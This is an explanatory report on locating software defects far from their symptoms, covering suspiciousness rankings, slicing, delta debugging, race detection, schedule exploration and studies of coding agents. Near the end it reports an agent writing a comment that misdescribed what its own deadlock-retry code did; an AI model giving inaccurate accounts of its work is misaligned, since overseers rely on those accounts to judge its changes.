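The method does worse when the failure is far from the defect. Suppose an agent working for a wholesaler writes a line of pricing code that rounds discounts wrongly on orders of more than 1,000 items. Of the wholesaler's 196 tests, 100 run this line. Four of those 100 price a large order and fail later, at a line in the invoicing module that raises an error when a total is wrong. The other 96 price small orders and pass.

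All four failing tests and 96 of the 192 passing tests run the faulty line, so its Ochiai score is 4/√(4 × 100) = 0.2. Only the four failing tests run the line that raises the error, so that line scores 4/√(4 × 4) = 1.0. Tarantula gives the faulty line 0.67, because half of the passing tests run it, and gives the line that raises the error 1.0. Both formulas therefore rank the line that raises the error above the line that causes it.

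The formulas are working as designed. The program runs the error line only after something has gone wrong, so running that line predicts failure perfectly. The pricing line is a weaker predictor because the program also runs it in normal use, usually without harm.

A test can run a defect and still pass because it meets only some of the four conditions for exposing the defect. Researchers call this coincidental correctness. Each such test lowers the defect's score. If an agent added 300 more tests with small orders, the faulty line's Ochiai score would fall from 0.2 to 0.1.

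Removing 90 of these 96 tests would raise the faulty line's score to only 0.63. Removing all of them would raise it to 1.0, which only ties with the error line. Choosing which tests to remove would also require knowing where the defect is.

Defects that consist of a missing line raise another difficulty, because no existing line is wrong. Such defects are common. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) found that 28.8% of developers' fixes in Defects4J, a collection of 854 Java bugs, and 20.0% of those in SWE-bench Verified only added lines.

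A ranking can still point to the right area of the code. In the discount cache, the missing line belongs in the withdrawal code. If four failing tests and only 12 passing ones withdraw a discount, that code scores 4/√(4 × 16) = 0.5, well above the pricing code that many tests run but still below the error line. The method can therefore do reasonably well on a distant defect if the defect lies in code that few tests run.

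### Following dependencies backwards

Dynamic slicing traces how values and decisions in a single run depended on each other. It starts from the wrong value at the failure and finds the instruction that wrote it, then the instructions that produced the values used there and the branches that decided whether each instruction would run. Repeating this gives a slice, the set of all instructions that contributed to the wrong value. A watchpoint does something similar for one value at a time, while a slicing tool follows every dependency automatically.

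For the discount cache, the slice could start at the invoicing check, which compares two amounts. The amount on the invoice depends on stored prices, which depend on the cached discount and therefore on the code that filled the cache. The expected amount depends on the discount in the database, which the withdrawal code had removed. The slice therefore contains both the pricing code and the withdrawal code, and leaves out unrelated work such as printing addresses. The 96 harmless passing tests in the rounding example wouldn't affect a slice, because slicing doesn't count tests.

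But a slice that starts only from the incorrect price would leave out the withdrawal code, because that code never touched the cache. In general, a slice contains only what influenced a value, so it omits anything that should have influenced it but didn't. Suppose a program sets a discount to 10% and should reset it to zero if a flag is on, but the flag is wrongly off. A slice from the discount contains the line that set it to 10% but may omit the flag test, because no instruction inside that branch ran.

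Slices are also incomplete wherever the tool loses track of a dependency. Like a watchpoint, a slice of the invoicing job alone would stop at the database. Even if the tool also recorded the pricing program, it would have to match each database read with the earlier write. Library code that the tool doesn't record leaves similar gaps.

Even a complete slice doesn't show which of its instructions is wrong. In a long run, the slice may contain a large part of the program, because nearly everything contributed to the failure. Sahoo's method narrowed the slice by combining backward tracing with invariants and keeping only the steps that also looked unusual.

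### Testing a cause by changing the run

Delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller developed, finds causes by experiment. Its simplest use is to shorten a failing input. Suppose an eight-step test of the discount cache fails, and only three of the steps matter to the failure. Step 2 is an order, step 5 withdraws the discount and step 7 is another order.

The tool first runs each half of the test separately. Both halves pass, because neither contains all three steps needed to cause the failure. It then divides the test into quarters and tries leaving out each one. The test still fails without steps 3 and 4, so the tool discards them. Next it tries leaving out single steps, and discards 1, 6 and 8. It stops when leaving out any remaining step would make the test pass. The remaining steps are an order, a withdrawal and another order. The same search can also narrow down a set of code changes.

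Zeller extended the idea from inputs to the state of a running program. His tool takes a failing run and a similar passing run, pauses both at matching points and lists the variables that differ. It copies some of the failing run's values into the passing run and lets that run continue. If the run now fails, the cause is among the copied values, and the tool keeps dividing and retesting them until only a few remain. Repeating this at later points gives a chain of causes from the input to the failure.

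For the discount cache, a good passing run would withdraw the discount before the customer's first order, so that the cache never holds the old value. Just before the last order, the passing and failing runs differ in the cache entry and in the customer's order history. Copying the history from the failing run into the passing run doesn't change the result if the earlier order has already been invoiced, but copying the 10% cache entry makes the invoicing check fail. Later in the run, copying the wrong stored price also makes it fail. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the tool changed one value and the result changed.

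Getting from the stale entry to the missing line still takes judgment. The method also needs a passing run that resembles the failing one, and there may not be one. If the runs take different paths early on, they have no matching points to compare. Mixing their values can create a state that the program could never reach on its own, such as a list whose recorded length is wrong, and the program may then crash for an unrelated reason.

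The number of tests needed also varies widely. With 1,024 differences between two runs, the standard algorithm needs about 20 tests in a good case and about a million in the worst. Eisenstadt's simulation took three hours to crash, so even 20 full runs would take 60 hours.

### Do rankings help programmers and agents?

Researchers usually evaluate a localization method by how high it ranks the faulty line, which assumes a programmer will recognise the defect on reaching it. Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, tested this with 34 graduate students who debugged a Tetris game and an XML parser. A Tarantula ranking helped the stronger programmers on the easier task but didn't help on the harder one. Participants jumped around the list instead of reading down it, and some looked at the faulty line without realising it was wrong.

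Parnin and Orso also changed the rankings by hand, moving the faulty line from 7th place to 35th in Tetris and from 83rd to 16th in the XML parser. Neither change made a significant difference to the participants' success. The experiment was small and could have missed a modest effect, but it gives little support to the idea that a slightly better ranking makes debugging faster.

The results can also depend on which bugs the methods are tested on. In *Evaluating and Improving Fault Localization*, Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017) re-examined ten published claims that one method was better than another. On 2,995 artificial faults, seven of the claims held up statistically, though only three of the differences were large enough to matter. On 310 real faults from the same six programs, every comparison either refuted the claim or found no meaningful difference between the methods. An artificial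 fault is usually a small change to one existing line, so a test of artificial faults would include few bugs caused by missing lines, if any.

Agents don't seem to gain much from a ranking either. In another experiment by Smytzek and colleagues, an agent using Qwen3.5 resolved about 118 of 300 issues by itself and 126 when given the ten most suspicious methods. It resolved 150 when given the failing tests and their output, and about 198 when given FORECAST's list of the conditions and values that set the failing run apart. With the same list in random order, it resolved only 150, so knowing the order of events accounted for much of the benefit.

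The list often helped even when it didn't include the right place. In 134 of the 300 issues, no entry was in a file that the developers later changed. Across five agents with Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of these issues resolved still rose by 20.7 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for the other issues. This suggests that an agent can work out the rest of the path from a good description of part of it, which is encouraging for distant causes.

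FORECAST records at most 2 GB per test by default, so it can miss a cause that appears late in a long run. It also took a median of 40 minutes of machine time per issue, even for tests that finish quickly. Because it only observes differences between runs, it can't confirm that removing a difference would prevent the failure, as delta debugging can.

### Language models and the clues they start from

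Language models can locate faults using what a line is meant to do, as well as which tests run it. *Enhancing LLM-based Fault Localization with a Functionality-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework* (Shi, Li and Chen, 2025) presents FaR-Loc, a tool that works in three steps. First, a model reads the failing test and its stack trace and describes what the program failed to do. A search then goes through the methods that the test ran and picks the 40 that best match this description. Finally, the model reads and ranks these 40 methods.

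With GPT-4.1 mini, an old model, FaR-Loc ranked a faulty method first for 228 of 381 Defects4J bugs, compared with 80 for Ochiai. It ranked one in the top five for 304 bugs, compared with 196 for Ochiai. But its results varied with the size of the search. It ranked a faulty method first for 54 of 61 bugs in the Lang project and for only 51 of 130 in Closure, where a failing test runs 634 methods on average.

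Newer agents do very well on small programs. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* reports that three current models found between 98.2% and 99.9% of the faults in its original programs just by reading the code. Each program had a precise description and one deliberately altered line, and most were under 25 lines long. In programs that short, the cause can't be far from the failure. Success on altered lines also may not carry over to real bugs, given Pearson and colleagues' results.

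Defects4J uses real bugs, but its tests and stack traces give localization tools a lot of help. The failing tests come from the version of each project in which the developers had already fixed the bug, so whoever wrote a test usually knew the cause and could aim the test at it. When Shi, Li and Chen removed the stack traces, the number of bugs for which FaR-Loc ranked the faulty code first fell from 216 to 195 (using Gemini 2.0 Flash).

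In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) gave agents only the failing test, with no stack trace and no way to run the program. Requiring the agent to trace how each suspicious piece of code could produce the failure improved accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points over letting it reason freely. Ugare and Chandra counted a bug as located only if the agent's top predictions covered all of the faulty lines. However, the agents still had a test that targeted the bug.

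In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen list twelve recent localization methods based on language models, all of which start from a failing test or a written description of the problem. They then gave the output of six of these methods to repair agents, using three models. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the agents repaired slightly fewer bugs with the suggestions than without them, but no difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

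The suggestions could add little, because agents without them already opened a file that needed changing in 88.6% to 99.4% of runs. The researchers read 40 of these unaided runs closely, and in all of them the agent began its search from a clue in the input. In 30, it first searched for a name that appeared in the bug report or failing test. In seven, it opened a file that the clues named directly, and in three it guessed the name of a class from the name of a test.

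To measure how much references to places in the code help, the researchers rewrote 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified without them. The share that GPT-5.6 Luna repaired fell from 73.4% to 68.4%. Telling the model the correct file then added 4.0 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the original issues. Giving it both the correct functions and a description of the cause raised the share to 81.4%, but a model had written those descriptions with access to the developers' fix, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than to what a tool could achieve today.

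A drop of five points is fairly small. A clear description of the symptom may be enough for most of these bugs, which usually need a change to only one file. The model may also have memorized some of the projects' fixes during training. Either way, the result is weak evidence about failures whose symptoms point to the wrong part of a program.

### Results by distance

*DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on such failures. It contains 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. Each agent received an incident report and the code from before the fix, and had to name the blocks of code responsible. Three people had identified the correct blocks for each bug. The main score is the share of these blocks that an agent found.

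Only 45 of the reports had a usable stack trace. In 26 of those traces, the first function from the project's own code was in a different component from the defect, and it was in a file that needed fixing in only 13. GPT-6 Astra, the best performer, found 72.6% of the responsible blocks overall. It found the right files more often (86.1%), but fewer than half of the blocks it named were correct.

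GPT-6 Astra did much better when the bug report named a faulty function. Among bugs reported without a stack trace, it found 94.8% of the blocks for the 16 whose reports named a faulty function and 65.6% for the 42 whose reports mentioned no faulty function, class or file.

The hardest group of bugs had stack traces that began in another component and reports that named none of the faulty code. Twelve of the 17 combinations of model and agent software found less than 40% of the blocks in this group. GPT-5.2-Codex found 14.3%, compared with 44.9% when the report had no stack trace and named none of the faulty code. A stack trace that leads to the wrong component may be worse than none. However, this group has only seven bugs, so the comparison is very uncertain. *DataTrace* (2026), a study of data pipelines, also found that accuracy fell with distance. For GPT-5, it fell from 0.88 when the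 cause was one step away to 0.67 when it was three steps away.

One of the bugs closely resembles the discount cache. ZooKeeper, a system that keeps data consistent across servers, had begun keeping its in-memory database when a server restarted, to shorten the interruption. That copy could differ from the log on disk, which left servers with different data. The bug report described the problem in terms of how servers elect a leader, so agents often searched only the directory for that code. The main defect was in the shutdown function, one directory up, so their keyword searches couldn't find it.

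Jiang and colleagues call this tunnel vision. Only 26 of the 124 runs they could analyse ended with a diagnosis outside the first two source files the agent had opened, and only nine of the 80 successful runs did. Some of this is harmless, because an agent that starts in the right file has no reason to leave it. But it also means few successes came from an agent abandoning its first idea.

A wrong diagnosis can also mislead whoever does the repair. In a trial on six bugs, a repair agent chose a correct block to edit in 50.0% of attempts when it received a good diagnosis, 11.1% when it received none and 0% when it received a poor one. The trial was too small for the exact figures to be reliable, but it gives an overseer good reason to ask for evidence linking the proposed cause to the symptom before letting an agent act on the diagnosis.

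Running the diagnosis several times is an easy extra check. GPT-6 Astra's score varied noticeably between attempts on 14 of the 120 bugs. For GPT-5.5, this happened on 12 of the 42 bugs with no stack trace and no faulty code named in the report, but on only two of the 16 where the report named a faulty function. Disagreement between attempts suggests that the agent is guessing, but agreement is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right, because every attempt may start from the same misleading clue.

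## Can race detectors find timing defects before they cause a failure?

Most fault localization needs a reproducible failure, which is especially hard to get when a defect depends on timing. Many programs run several threads at once, which are separate sequences of instructions that share memory. The operating system schedules these threads differently from one run to the next, so a test can pass a thousand times and then fail with the same inputs.

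A common timing defect is the data race, in which two threads access the same memory without synchronisation and at least one of them writes to it. Race detectors can report a data race even in a run that doesn't fail.

Suppose the wholesaler's program keeps a running balance of what each customer owes. To speed up the program, a coding agent changes it to handle web orders in thread A and phone orders in thread B. A customer who owes $500 places a $100 order online and a $40 order by phone at about the same time. To add an order, a thread reads the balance, adds the price and writes back the result. The balance should end at $640. But if both threads read $500 before either writes, thread A writes $600, thread B writes $540, and the later write erases the earlier one.

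The two reads and two writes can happen in six different sequences, four of which lose an order. In practice the loss is much rarer than four in six, because each update takes a tiny fraction of a second and the threads' updates seldom overlap. It may never happen in testing. In live use, it produces no error but leaves the balance too low, and the first symptom may be a mismatch in the annual accounts.

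### Checking which locks protect a value

The usual protection is a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. If both threads take the same lock before reading the balance and release it after writing, their updates can't overlap. Suppose the agent's code takes the lock in thread A but not in thread B.

A 1997 tool called Eraser popularized the lock-set method, which looks for a lock that the program holds every time it accesses a value. All locks start as candidates. After each access, the tool removes the locks that the thread wasn't holding. If no candidates remain, the tool reports a possible race.

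Suppose the program has one lock for balances and another for stock levels. Thread A holds only the balance lock when it accesses the balance, so that lock becomes the only candidate for protecting it. Thread B then accesses the balance without holding any lock, which leaves no candidates. The tool reports a possible race on the balance, even if B runs a minute after A.

The method therefore depends very little on timing, but it can raise false alarms because programs can keep threads in order without locks. For example, thread A might prepare an invoice and pass it to thread B through a queue. No lock protects the invoice, but B can't access it until A has finished.

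### Happens-before order and vector clocks

A more precise method checks whether the program guarantees the order of two accesses. One event "happens before" another if the program's synchronisation forces it to come first. Within a thread, each step happens before the next. Between threads, releasing a lock happens before the next time a thread takes it, and sending a message happens before receiving it. These links form chains, so if A happens before B and B happens before C, then A happens before C. Two accesses to the same memory are a race if at least one is a write and neither happens before the other.

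Detectors track this order with vector clocks. Each thread's clock has one number for every thread. A thread's own number counts its progress, and the other numbers record how much of each other thread's work is certain to have come first. When a thread releases a lock, the detector saves a copy of the thread's clock with the lock and then adds one to the thread's own number. When another thread takes that lock, the detector merges the saved clock into that thread's clock, keeping the larger number for each thread.

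In the run below, thread A finishes its update before thread B starts. Each clock lists A's number, then B's.

| Step | A's clock | B's clock | Clock saved with the lock | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | $500 |
| A takes the lock | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | $500 |
| A reads $500 and writes $600 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | $600 |
| A releases the lock | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | $600 |
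| B reads $600 without the lock: **race reported** | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | $600 |
| B writes $640 | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | $640 |

When A wrote the balance, the detector recorded A's own number, which was 1. When B reads the balance, B's clock has only 0 for A, so nothing guarantees that A's write came first. The detector reports a race at that moment, even though B has read the right balance and goes on to write the correct total.

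If B had taken the lock first, the detector would have merged (0, 1) with (1, 0) to get (1, 1). B's number for A would then be 1, which covers A's write, so the detector would report nothing.

Vector clocks use a lot of memory when a program has many threads. Chabbi and Ramanathan (2022), in *A Study of Real-World Data Races in Golang*, examined programs at Uber written in Go, a language whose lightweight threads are called goroutines. The median Go process had 2,048 goroutines, so storing a full clock for each would take about four million numbers. FastTrack, a method from 2009, uses less memory by storing one thread ID and one number for most memory accesses instead of a whole clock. ThreadSanitizer, the detector that comes with Go and with the main C and C++ compilers, also uses vector clocks.

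### What a race report shows

A race detector has to record the earlier of two accesses to compare them, and it can save that access's stack trace too. Go's race reports therefore show both stack traces and whether each access was a read or a write. An ordinary crash report would leave out the earlier access.

A race detector removes most of the distance between a defect and the symptom an overseer sees. It reports the race when the second of the two conflicting accesses runs, possibly before any value is wrong, and it identifies where both are in the code. The defect can still go undetected for a long time, but only until a test runs both accesses with the detector on.

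A race detector's report lists two lines of code, but the root cause may be in either line or in a missing lock elsewhere. A single missing lock can produce several reports. Uber's engineers fixed 1,011 races with 790 patches, which suggests that about a fifth of the reports shared a cause with another.

Some races are hard to spot even when both conflicting lines are visible. *DR.FIX* (Behrang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common example from Uber, in which a function and a background task both store their errors in a variable called `err`. In Go, `=` assigns a value to an existing variable, while `:=` creates a new one. The programmer wrote `=` in the background task where `:=` was needed, so the two shared one variable. If one succeeded, it could overwrite the other's error before the program checked it, and the program would continue as though both had succeeded.

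Chabbi and Ramanathan describe another case in which the racing write was in a block of code that Go runs only when the surrounding function returns. No code after the launch of the background task visibly touched the shared variable, and the developer couldn't understand the defect even after the tool reported it.

### What race detectors miss

These detectors check only the code that runs. If the wholesaler's tests handle one order at a time, the detector will never see the two threads touch the same balance.

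Happens-before detection also depends partly on timing. Suppose thread B updates the balance without the lock, then takes the lock for another purpose. If B goes first, A's clock picks up B's progress when A takes the lock. B's update then appears to come before A's, and the detector reports nothing. If A goes first, the detector reports the race.

With race detection on, Go programs typically take 2 to 20 times as long to run and use 5 to 10 times as much memory, according to Chabbi and Ramanathan. AddressSanitizer, by comparison, typically doubles the running time.

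Some races are harmless, but it is risky to let an agent dismiss a report for that reason. If two threads update a rough count of page views, an occasional lost view may not matter. But the C and C++ standards place no limits on what a program with a data race may do, so a race that looks harmless in the source code can cause trouble after the compiler rearranges the code.

A program without data races can still have timing defects. Suppose an agent responds to the race report by taking the lock to read the balance, releasing it, adding the price, and taking the lock again to write. If both threads do this, every access is protected and the detector reports nothing. But both threads can read $500 before either writes, so the program can lose an order. This is an atomicity violation, in which another thread interrupts a sequence of steps that should happen as a unit.

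That edit treats a symptom, like the fixes described earlier, but here the underlying defect is one of timing. Before the edit, a race detector could find the defect even in a run that produced the right total, but afterwards it can be found only in a run that loses an order. Behrang and colleagues warn that simply adding locks around the reported accesses can produce wrong fixes that may be harder to detect than the original race.

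Locks can also cause a deadlock, in which threads wait for each other forever. Thread A might hold the balance lock and wait for the stock lock while thread B holds the stock lock and waits for the balance lock. A deadlock at least has an obvious symptom, because part of the program stops.

A race detector wouldn't find the defect in the discount cache, because that defect can produce a wrong price with only one thread. Race detectors also don't cover conflicts between database transactions, such as the locking incidents that Pinto (2026) describes in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*.

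### Trying different schedules

To find atomicity violations and deadlocks, a test has to run the threads' steps in an order that causes them. A testing tool can control this order, called the schedule, instead of leaving it to the operating system.

A tool can try every schedule only for very small programs, because two threads with 500 steps each can interleave in about 10²⁹⁹ ways. But most timing defects don't depend on the exact position of every step. For example, an order is lost whenever each thread reads the balance before the other writes it. This defect has a depth of 2 because it has two ordering requirements.

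Probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT) makes use of this. At the start of each run, it gives the threads random priorities and always runs the highest-priority thread that isn't waiting. For a defect of depth d, it also picks d − 1 random steps at which to move the running thread to the bottom of the order. If a program has n threads and takes k steps in total, each run triggers the defect with a probability of at least

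1 / (n × k^(d−1)).

Suppose the wholesaler's test has 2 threads and 1,000 steps. To lose an order, PCT could start with thread A and switch to B just after A has read the balance. B then completes its update, and A resumes and overwrites it. The chance that A starts with the higher priority is 1/2, and the chance that the switch falls at the right step is 1/1,000, so the bound is 1/2,000 per run. (The same thing can happen with the threads' roles reversed, so the true chance here is higher.)

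If each run has a 1 in 2,000 chance of triggering the defect, about 6,000 runs give a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, because (1 − 1/2,000)^6,000 is about 0.05. At a tenth of a second per run, that takes ten minutes of machine time. For a defect of depth 3 in the same test, the bound on the chance per run falls to 1 in 2 million, so reaching 95% takes about 6 million runs, or roughly a week.

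Repeating a test under the normal scheduler provides no such guarantee, because the operating system tends to run threads in similar patterns each time. A thousand ordinary runs may cover very few distinct schedules. When a controlled run fails, the tool can repeat the same schedule, which avoids much of the difficulty of recording a rare failure.

But the bound applies only to triggering the defect. The test still has to detect the result, for instance by checking that the final balance is $640. A race detector doesn't need that check, and it can often report a race on an ordinary schedule. So it makes sense to run a race detector first and use schedule exploration for the defects it can't detect.

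### Race detection at Uber

Uber provides the best evidence of how race detection works in a large company. Chabbi and Ramanathan report that data races had repeatedly caused outages there, some of which took down important customer services for hours. In April 2021, the company began running its Go tests with the race detector every day, on a codebase of about 46 million lines with more than 100,000 unit tests. In about six months the detector found over 2,000 races, and 210 engineers fixed about half of them. After the backlog of old races was reported, about five new reports still appeared each day.

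These were ordinary unit tests, and most of the races they exposed had presumably gone unnoticed. Some were probably harmless, so the counts don't show how many would ever have caused a failure.

At first, Uber tested merged code daily and assigned each race to a developer afterwards, rather than using the detector to block merges. Blocking merges could have held up the wrong change, because a race might stay hidden when its author submits the code and then appear in the tests of somebody else's unrelated change. The detector also raised the 95th percentile of test running time from 25 minutes to about 100. But with daily testing and later assignment, the number of open races fell while the researchers were pressing developers to fix them, and rose again when they stopped.

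By 2025, the code had grown to about 100 million lines, and Behrang and colleagues report that the system had found more than 8,000 races in three years. It was finding 5 to 15 a day among about 1,500 daily code changes, or roughly one per 100 to 300 changes. Some of these races were in old code whose concurrent operations had run in a new order. By then, Uber had started blocking changes that triggered a previously unseen race, accepting that it would sometimes block a change that hadn't introduced the race.

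That policy seems to suit coding agents even better. An agent can wait 100 minutes for a test result without losing track of its work, and it can investigate whether its change caused the race. Running the same test on the old code helps less than it does with ordinary failures, because whether the detector catches a race depends on timing, so one clean run doesn't show that the race is new.

Developers at Uber took an average of 11 days to fix a race, so Behrang and colleagues built Dr.Fix, which uses a language model to write the patch. From a race report, Dr.Fix reduces the code involved to a skeleton that keeps only the threading operations and the racing variables. It then searches a database of past repairs for one with a similar skeleton and gives that repair to the model as an example. Without the skeleton, searches tended to match code about the same business topic rather than code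 with the same kind of race.

Over 18 months, Dr.Fix produced patches for 224 of 404 races, and developers accepted 193 of them after review, just under half of all the races. The races it resolved took an average of three days, though that time may be short partly because they were easier. Dr.Fix used models that are now well out of date, such as GPT-4o and o1-preview, so a current version could probably fix more. Developers accepted these repairs into a working product, so the result is stronger evidence than a benchmark score. It also shows how much a good report helps, because each repair started with both conflicting accesses already identified.

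### Concurrent code written by models

In *CONCUR*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to write small multithreaded Java programs. The 115 problems were 43 textbook exercises and 72 variations on them. The researchers checked each program with Java Pathfinder, a tool that systematically explores thread schedules within set limits, so a program couldn't pass just because one run happened to go well.

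GPT-5 did best, passing 77.4% of the problems on its first attempt. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 67.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 66.1%. Across these models' 345 first attempts, the checker reported 18 races and 13 deadlocks. Many of the other failures were exceptions, and some were caused by problems with the checker itself, including 15 for Claude Opus 4.1. Current models would probably score higher, but the tasks were much simpler than adding threads to an existing program.

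Programs that passed the checker could still be wrong. The researchers read 115 that had passed and found mistakes in nine, such as using the wrong variable or never making the threads interact. A search through schedules can find races and deadlocks without a description of what the program should do, but it can't check whether the program does it.

Agents also struggle to write tests that trigger the memory accesses a race detector needs to check. Cai, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ConCovUp* using nine widely used C and C++ libraries. They listed pairs of places in the code that access the same shared variable, where at least one writes to it. A test covers a pair if different threads reach the two places and access the same memory address. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote tests that covered an average of 36.6% of these pairs.

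ConCovUp raised average coverage to 68.1% with the same model. It first uses program analysis to list the shared accesses. For each one, an agent works backwards through the code to find inputs that would reach it. Another agent writes a test with two threads, runs it, and uses the coverage results to improve it, for up to three rounds. The list alone raised coverage only to 39.2%, so most of the gain came from working out how to reach the accesses and from the feedback.

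Many of the remaining gaps arose because the test threads shared no memory. In the tests generated for the compression library zlib, for example, several threads called the right functions at the same time, but each thread often had its own data. A race detector would have had no race to report in such a test, but a reader could easily mistake it for a good test of thread safety.

ThreadSanitizer gave 19 warnings when it ran on ConCovUp's tests. Warnings aren't confirmed defects, and higher coverage doesn't mean the threads ran in a dangerous order. Cai and colleagues don't try to vary the thread schedules, and they suggest combining ConCovUp's tests with tools that do.

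### Finding races by reading the code

Running a race detector takes time and suitable tests, so a model that could find races just by reading the code would be useful. In *Assessing Large Language Models in Verifying Concurrent Programs*, Jain and Purandare (2026) tested several models on small programs from a public collection used in software-verification contests. GPT-5 was the best at finding timing defects under the simplest assumption about memory, that all threads see all writes in the same order.

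Some processors let one thread see another thread's writes out of order. If thread A stores a new price and then sets a "ready" flag, thread B may see the flag before it sees the price. Jain and Purandare also tested the models on 25 tiny programs that check for effects like this, and no model could reliably predict the results. So a model that finds ordinary races well may still miss a defect that appears only on certain hardware.

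Two other studies used programs from the same collection. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) asked 14 models whether C programs had particular kinds of defects. For data races, accuracy ranged from 37% to 97% depending on the model. Although the programs were all short, defects were much harder to recognise in the longer ones. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised 92.0% of defects of all kinds overall, but only 77.7% in programs of 101 to 200 lines.

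*DRPBench* tested 15 models on a harder task, identifying the racing variables and lines in 1,003 programs. Gemini 3 scored highest, with 74.9% on a measure that combines the share of reported races that are real with the share of real races that are reported. Most models scored below 60%. They did worse when a shared variable appeared in many places, and when a program used its own form of synchronisation instead of standard locks.

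Both of those conditions are common in large programs, so the results support using a model to suggest where a race might be, but not to replace a detector. A happens-before report, unlike a model's answer, is based on two accesses that occurred in a run.

### Can agents repair timing defects?

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) present ConFixAgent in *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor*. It uses a checker, Java Pathfinder, to look for a schedule that makes the program fail. It then filters out code that can't be involved, such as methods whose shared accesses always happen in a fixed order, and asks a model for a patch. If the checker still finds a failure, the model gets the new error report and tries again, up to five times.

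Using an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, ConFixAgent repaired only 4 of 10 deadlocks but 29 of 33 other bugs. Over five trials, it repaired an average of 76% of all the bugs, compared with 40% for SWE-agent, a general coding agent. Removing irrelevant code was a large part of its advantage, since its average was only 62% when the model was given the whole program.

Li and colleagues classed 22 of the 33 bugs in the benchmark programs as atomicity violations and only 8 as data races. The proportions may not match those in live projects, but they show why a repair agent shouldn't stop just because a race detector finds no races. HIPPODROME, a more established tool, concentrates on data races. In several of the programs it fixed races that weren't the root cause of the failure, and it also added unnecessary locks.

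The benchmark was favourable to ConFixAgent because most of the programs had fewer than 300 lines and the researchers left out bugs that Java Pathfinder couldn't detect. In a live project, finding a thread schedule that triggers the bug is often the hardest part.

The researchers also ran each repaired program 100 times under random scheduling and reviewed every final patch by hand. The runs add little reassurance, because if a remaining defect had a 1 in 2,000 chance of appearing in each run, 100 runs would reveal it only about 5% of the time. The manual review mattered more, because a patch can remove the failure by changing what the program does. In one unsuccessful repair, the model increased the number of threads instead of correcting how they worked together.

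## Can logs and traces from a running system lead an agent to the cause?

Race detectors and schedule checkers work on test runs. When a defect gets past them and causes a failure in live use, an investigator often has only what the system recorded about itself at the time. Engineers call these records telemetry, and there are three main kinds.

A log is a series of timestamped messages, such as "connection refused", that programmers have programmed the software to write. A metric is a number measured at regular intervals, such as a service's requests per minute or the share that fail. A distributed trace records one request's path through every service that handles it. Each service adds a span, which records the operation, how long it took, whether it succeeded and the span of the operation that called it. Unlike an entry in a stack trace, a span remains available after the call has returned.

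*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a fault in one service that shows up in another. In a demonstration web shop, a configuration fault left the inventory service's address pointing to no running program. The shopping-cart service could no longer reach the inventory service, so the cart's error rate rose from 0.017 to 0.325 and its log filled with refused connections. The inventory service reported no errors, but its traffic fell from about 1,450 requests a minute to none.

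Two statistical tools that look for rising metrics ranked the inventory service's request count second to last among 373 metrics, because it had fallen. The agent mABC followed the chain of calls but examined only the calls each service received, so it stopped at the cart. Codex found the cause in seven commands by comparing every metric before and during the incident, then reading the logs from the minutes around its start.

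The wholesaler's discount cache would leave much less evidence to find. After an account manager withdraws the discount on day 40, the pricing code still answers every request promptly and without errors, so its metrics and spans look normal. The log may correctly record the withdrawal. A trace of the invoicing job on day 70 covers only that job, because the orders were separate requests made days or weeks earlier. Telemetry is good at showing that a service has stopped, slowed down or returned errors, but it shows a wrong value only if somebody decided to record that value.

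### Eight database incidents in ten days

A November 2026 field study by Pinto describes how Claude Code diagnosed eight database incidents in ten days in a live program that sends marketing messages by WhatsApp, text and email. The agent could read all 406,000 lines of the code and run tests locally, but it had much less access to the live system. Some logs were behind a login it couldn't pass. It could write database queries, but a person had to run them, and a brief lock might be gone before the result came back.

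Three of the incidents didn't depend on concurrency, and the agent diagnosed them correctly from the start. For one of these, a memory shortage, the team added memory and left the underlying cause for later. The other five did depend on concurrency. In each of them, the agent first offered an explanation or fix that it later withdrew, though it eventually reached the right diagnosis. Testing a fix meant releasing it, which took about twelve minutes, and then watching live traffic.

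Most of these incidents involved transactions, which are groups of database changes that take effect together or not at all. A transaction that changes a row holds a lock on it, and other transactions must wait to change that row. In one incident, the program held a lock that its own next step needed, so it waited for itself until it timed out. The agent first tried saving the row earlier, but the logs then showed 12 more failures in six minutes. The agent had to write a small probe and release it to production to see which query held the lock, and the third fix worked.

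In another incident, a program was sending messages too slowly. The agent proposed six causes over several days, and measurements ruled out each one. The first was the checks that run before each message, which took only 0.34 seconds per 100 rows. The real cause was a setting that limited how many batches of unsent messages the program retried at a time.

The last incident involved a deadlock between transactions. The database writes a report listing each process, the lock it is waiting for and the process that holds that lock. The application stored error messages in a field of fixed length, which cut the report off. The agent could see that one process was waiting for a lock on a particular row, but not which process held it. The complete report was in the database server's log, which the agent couldn't read.

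The agent couldn't tell what had caused the deadlock, so it added code to retry whenever one occurred. Retrying is a common response to deadlocks, but this code first rolled back the whole transaction, which undid every change not yet saved. That included work from an earlier step in the same transaction, although the agent had written in a comment that only the failed step's work would be lost. The program's next read then failed with the same error the agent had just fixed elsewhere in the program. The eventual repair used a savepoint, a marker that lets a program undo only the changes made after it.

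### Was the problem access or reasoning?

Pinto concludes that the agent was limited mainly by its lack of access to production rather than by its reasoning. But while all five concurrency incidents involved missing access, four also involved a reasoning error. The exception was the program that waited for itself, where Pinto found no problem other than missing access.

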